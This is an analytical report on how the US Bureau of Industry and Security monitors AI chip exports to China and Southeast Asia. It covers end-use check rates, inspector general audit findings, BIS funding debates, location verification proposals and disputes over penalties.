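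The deadline probably sped up a recovery that had already begun. The chip controls issued the same day are another possible explanation, though it is not obvious why they would make the ministry more willing to admit American officers. From 2023 on, the effects of the policy can't be separated from those of reopening. Part of that year's increase came from BIS working through a backlog of dozens of listed parties, which may be why the count fell by about a quarter in fiscal 2024.

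A week after BIS announced the August 2023 removals, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing and agreed with her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, to set up an "export control enforcement information exchange". Officials held its first meeting there on August 29. The exchange let the two sides discuss enforcement regularly, but it began too late to explain the checks of the previous autumn. The removals may have been a gesture ahead of the visit, although BIS said each one followed a successful check.

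### The list and the threat in late 2026

There is little public evidence about access after 2024. The inspector general's series ends in September of that year. The latest change to the Unverified List appears to be from April 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) made five Chinese additions and three removals. The Unverified List and the Entity List both still operate, and in May 2026 BIS sought renewed approval for the paperwork companies use to request removal (BIS, *Entity List and Unverified List Requests*, 2026).

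The threat behind the memo has weakened. In July 2026, Legis1 described an eight-month freeze on new Entity List designations, which it linked to the trade truce Washington and Beijing reached in Busan, South Korea. As part of the truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. That suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, and Legis1 expected the freeze to last at least through the fall. During such a freeze, MOFCOM can leave a request unanswered for 120 days with little risk of the second step, an Entity List designation, though no public evidence shows that it has done so.

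The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still puts pressure on governments. In its November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, it warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It also threatened Entity listings, but only for foreign parties involved in the evasion. That threat does not cover a company that has merely gone unchecked, though the 2022 amendment would still allow BIS to list it.

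## Whether BIS checks enough to monitor chip exports

BIS checks a tiny share of exports to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 9,349,553 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and 642 post-shipment verifications, or one for about every 14,600 exports. The rate ranged from one in 33,000 in fiscal 2022 to one in 8,000 in fiscal 2023.

BIS objects to ratios like this. In its reply to the May 2026 audit of Russia-related checks, it wrote that the vast majority of US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that others, such as farm goods, are too low-risk to justify a visit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General answered that BIS still needed a better way to find the high-risk shipments.

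BIS overstated the jurisdiction point, since the EAR cover most ordinary commercial goods, including many that need no license. But it is right that a total that includes soybeans is a poor basis for judging how well it monitors chips. License applications match its work more closely. BIS handled more than 40,000 of them in 2023 and made about 1,440 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2024, or roughly one check for every 28 applications. This ratio is only a rough guide, because officers also check goods shipped without a license. The most useful ratio would compare AI chips checked with AI chips exported, but it is not public. US export records could not supply it, because factories in Taiwan make many of the chips and manufacturers often assemble the servers abroad, so the goods may never pass through an American port.

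A low ratio matters more for catching diverters than for estimating how common diversion is, because a visit can only catch the company visited. If officers picked 100 licensed chip shipments at random and found every server in place, BIS could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of all such shipments had gone missing, whether there were 5,000 shipments or 5 million. A few hundred random checks would therefore give a useful estimate of how common diversion is, at least the kind an officer can see.

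BIS does not choose its checks at random, so its results cannot provide that estimate. It told the auditors that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks ended unfavorable or unverified, and that this showed the checks were effective. But most of those were unfinished checks rather than detected violations. Without a random sample for comparison, nobody can tell how much better BIS's choices are than random ones.

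### What the audits found

For the June 2026 audit, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General obtained the records of all 642 verifications from BIS's case-management system and interviewed the staff responsible. It found that 99 were still open, some of them after years. These included the 23 checks that never took place, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The public version of the audit blacks out what the goods were. Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

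In 13 cases with unfavorable or unverified results, specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. In five cases they had not opened an investigative lead. BIS followed up on the cases after the auditors raised them.

One cause was that BIS's software cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open the records one by one. BIS agreed to monitor open checks and report on them to the head of export enforcement. It rejected the finding that its enforcement was inadequate and blamed "the last administration" for the weaknesses, although the period under review began in October 2019, during Trump's first term.

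The May audit covered an earlier step, how BIS chose its targets. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the Russia-related checks. Most did not say whether they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist looked at transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment or kept a record of the analysis behind their choices. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack." The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had also reported inconsistent selection in 2020.

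Follow-up was also weak. Only eight of 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List, and specialists admitted they should have nominated parties in 19 of the others. They added parties to the watch list promptly in only 26 of the 94 cases, and one addition took 706 days. These checks concerned Russia, but the same office uses the same software for checks in China.

BIS accepted most of the May recommendations but refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that the number depends on changing priorities and on officers' access, and that an arbitrary target would make officers rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. Rushing is a real danger, since a Sentinel team may visit five or six sites a day, but the auditors had asked for an assessment, not a quota. BIS has asked Congress for many more officers, but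 it can't easily show how many it needs without such an assessment.

### The case for more money

In December 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that BIS's budget for its core export control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Its workload grew over roughly the same period, with license applications rising from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023.

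The investigators also found gaps in coverage where the risk was high. Four American chipmakers sent nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, at a time when traders there were suspected of supplying Russia. BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, and none in neighboring Georgia. Officials told the investigators that they could and would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers.

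BIS's core computer systems date from 2006. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that analysts relied on Google searches and an old version of Excel. BIS staff estimated that they spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. The Senate investigators asked for a demonstration in August 2024 and concluded that the problems remained.

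The shortage of Mandarin speakers is harder to measure. A former official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's tenure. This is one person's undated recollection, but even a few would be a small number for an agency that has to read Chinese company records and contracts.

Investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also have heavy caseloads. BIS told Congress in 2025 that its field agents averaged 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. As a result, an unfavorable check can produce a lead that no agent has time to pursue.

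### What Congress has provided

The administration asked for $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million. The House committee's bill offered the full amount (Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025)), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025)). The final bill, which President Trump signed on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026)), provided $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

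The administration asked for much more for fiscal 2027. Kessler gave these figures for BIS's enforcement unit in July 2026.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The unit had already grown from 247 positions and $86 million in fiscal 2024, so the Senate report's description of a flat budget is somewhat out of date. However, published figures do not show how many of the 299 positions are filled.

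Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The House committee approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate committee's version is still a working draft, dated November 12. It would give BIS as a whole $414.2 million, $179 million more than in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). The increase would cover most of what Kessler sought. In September Congress passed a stopgap measure to fund the government through December 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Stopgaps usually hold agencies near the previous year's spending, so in early December BIS probably still has about its 2026 budget.

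### Whether more officers would catch more diverted chips

More officers would mean more checks only if they could get access. In mainland China they need MOFCOM's consent, so a shortage of officers may not be what limits visits. BIS has two officers in Beijing, and the mainland had perhaps 154 verifications in fiscal 2023, its busiest recent year. A two-person Sentinel team working at its usual pace would complete that many in about six weeks. The Beijing officers have other duties and travel long distances, but a third would add little unless the ministry scheduled more visits. Another officer would probably be more useful in Hong Kong, where checks appear to have continued while the mainland allowed none.

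The second assumption is that officers visit the right buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of chip buyers have diverted their servers. A thousand extra visits to randomly chosen buyers would reach about 20 diverters. If better analysis produced a list on which 10 percent were diverters, 200 visits would reach as many. Poor targeting therefore makes a new officer much less useful, and every extra visit adds to the paperwork that specialists were already failing to finish.

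In its 2027 request, the Commerce Department sought 290 more enforcement agents but only 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. BIS says it is working on automated analysis tools, subject to funding. Those tools and the staff to use them may well improve end-use checks more than most of the new agents would, though the agents would help with the backlog of investigations.

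The third assumption is that a visit to the declared address will expose the diversion. It often will if the chips have been moved, because the officer will find an empty rack or a company that cannot account for its servers. But smugglers may hide chips under a false description or buy them through a firm that never appears in BIS's records, which leaves BIS no address to visit. A visit also would not reveal remote use of the chips.

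More officers would catch more diverted chips where BIS has access and a good list of suspects, but they would help much less with blocked visits or rented computing power.

### Southeast Asia and the November 2026 rule

Southeast Asia is a strong candidate for new posts. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places where the risk of advanced chips being diverted is unacceptable. BIS's only export control officer in Southeast Asia is in Singapore, and it has none in Latin America. An officer in Kuala Lumpur could visit data centers in Malaysia more often, return without much planning, and get to know local companies and customs officials. BIS already counts Malaysia and Singapore among its enforcement partners, so access should be easier than in China. Kessler did not tell Congress where the 40 additional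 officials would go.

The rule also gives BIS more to check. The license requirement for Malaysia applies to all five countries, so BIS learns the buyers' names before shipment and can make pre-license checks. Exempt US-headquartered companies must still meet reporting requirements. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Data centers that already supplied significant computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license to continue doing so.

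This approach works better for remote use than site visits do, but it relies on companies to investigate customers they want to keep. BIS will need staff who can audit those investigations, which takes different skills from matching serial numbers.

### H200 sales and location tracking

The H200 is a powerful Nvidia AI chip, though not the company's most advanced. The Trump administration moved to allow sales of some advanced chips to China, but Roll Call reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate panel in April 2026 that no H200s had yet been sold there. BIS therefore had no H200 sales to verify after shipment and could check only prospective buyers. If sales go ahead, post-shipment checks will depend on MOFCOM's scheduling, and the 180-day limit would leave most of a chip's working life unchecked.

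Some members of Congress want chips to help verify their location. In one proposed method, a computer at a known site sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the computer were in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. A distant chip could pass as a nearby one only if someone copied its secret key or tampered with the system.

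A location-tracking system could test thousands of chips a day without MOFCOM's permission, and officers could concentrate on chips that failed the test or stopped responding. It would not identify someone using a chip remotely. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, some of them on advanced chips. There is no public confirmation that a location-tracking requirement had become law by early December.

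### Warren's charge and the penalty record

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, blames BIS's leaders more than its budget. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and processed 20 percent fewer applications than its 2019–2023 average. She cited reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review them himself and that BIS had declined to add more than 100 companies to the Entity List despite security concerns. She also wrote that BIS had added no one to that list since October 9, 2025.

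Warren also wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20 percent of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, not BIS alone, and she asked Kessler how many people BIS had lost. Her complaint that BIS had abandoned a Biden-era rule on AI chips without replacing it became somewhat weaker in November, when BIS issued the rule on remote access.

The administration points to rising penalties. Two weeks before Warren's letter, Kessler testified that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the previous year's. He said companies had treated violations as a cost of doing business before Trump returned to office.

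Penalties have increased since 2024, but starting from that year makes the increase look more impressive. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, a maker of computer drives, $300 million in a single case. A few large settlements can dominate a year's total, and since cases generally take four or five years, recent penalties may result largely from investigations that began under earlier leaders. Lutnick's argument that new agents would pay for themselves through fines also depends on large settlements, because it assumes that more agents would keep finding cases of that size.

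Penalties also serve a different purpose from listings. A fine punishes a company that the United States can reach, often years after the shipment. When an officer finds a front company in Malaysia, BIS needs to warn exporters before the next sale, and the Entity List is one of its main ways to do that. Hiring more officers will not fix the problem if BIS's leaders will not add names to the list.
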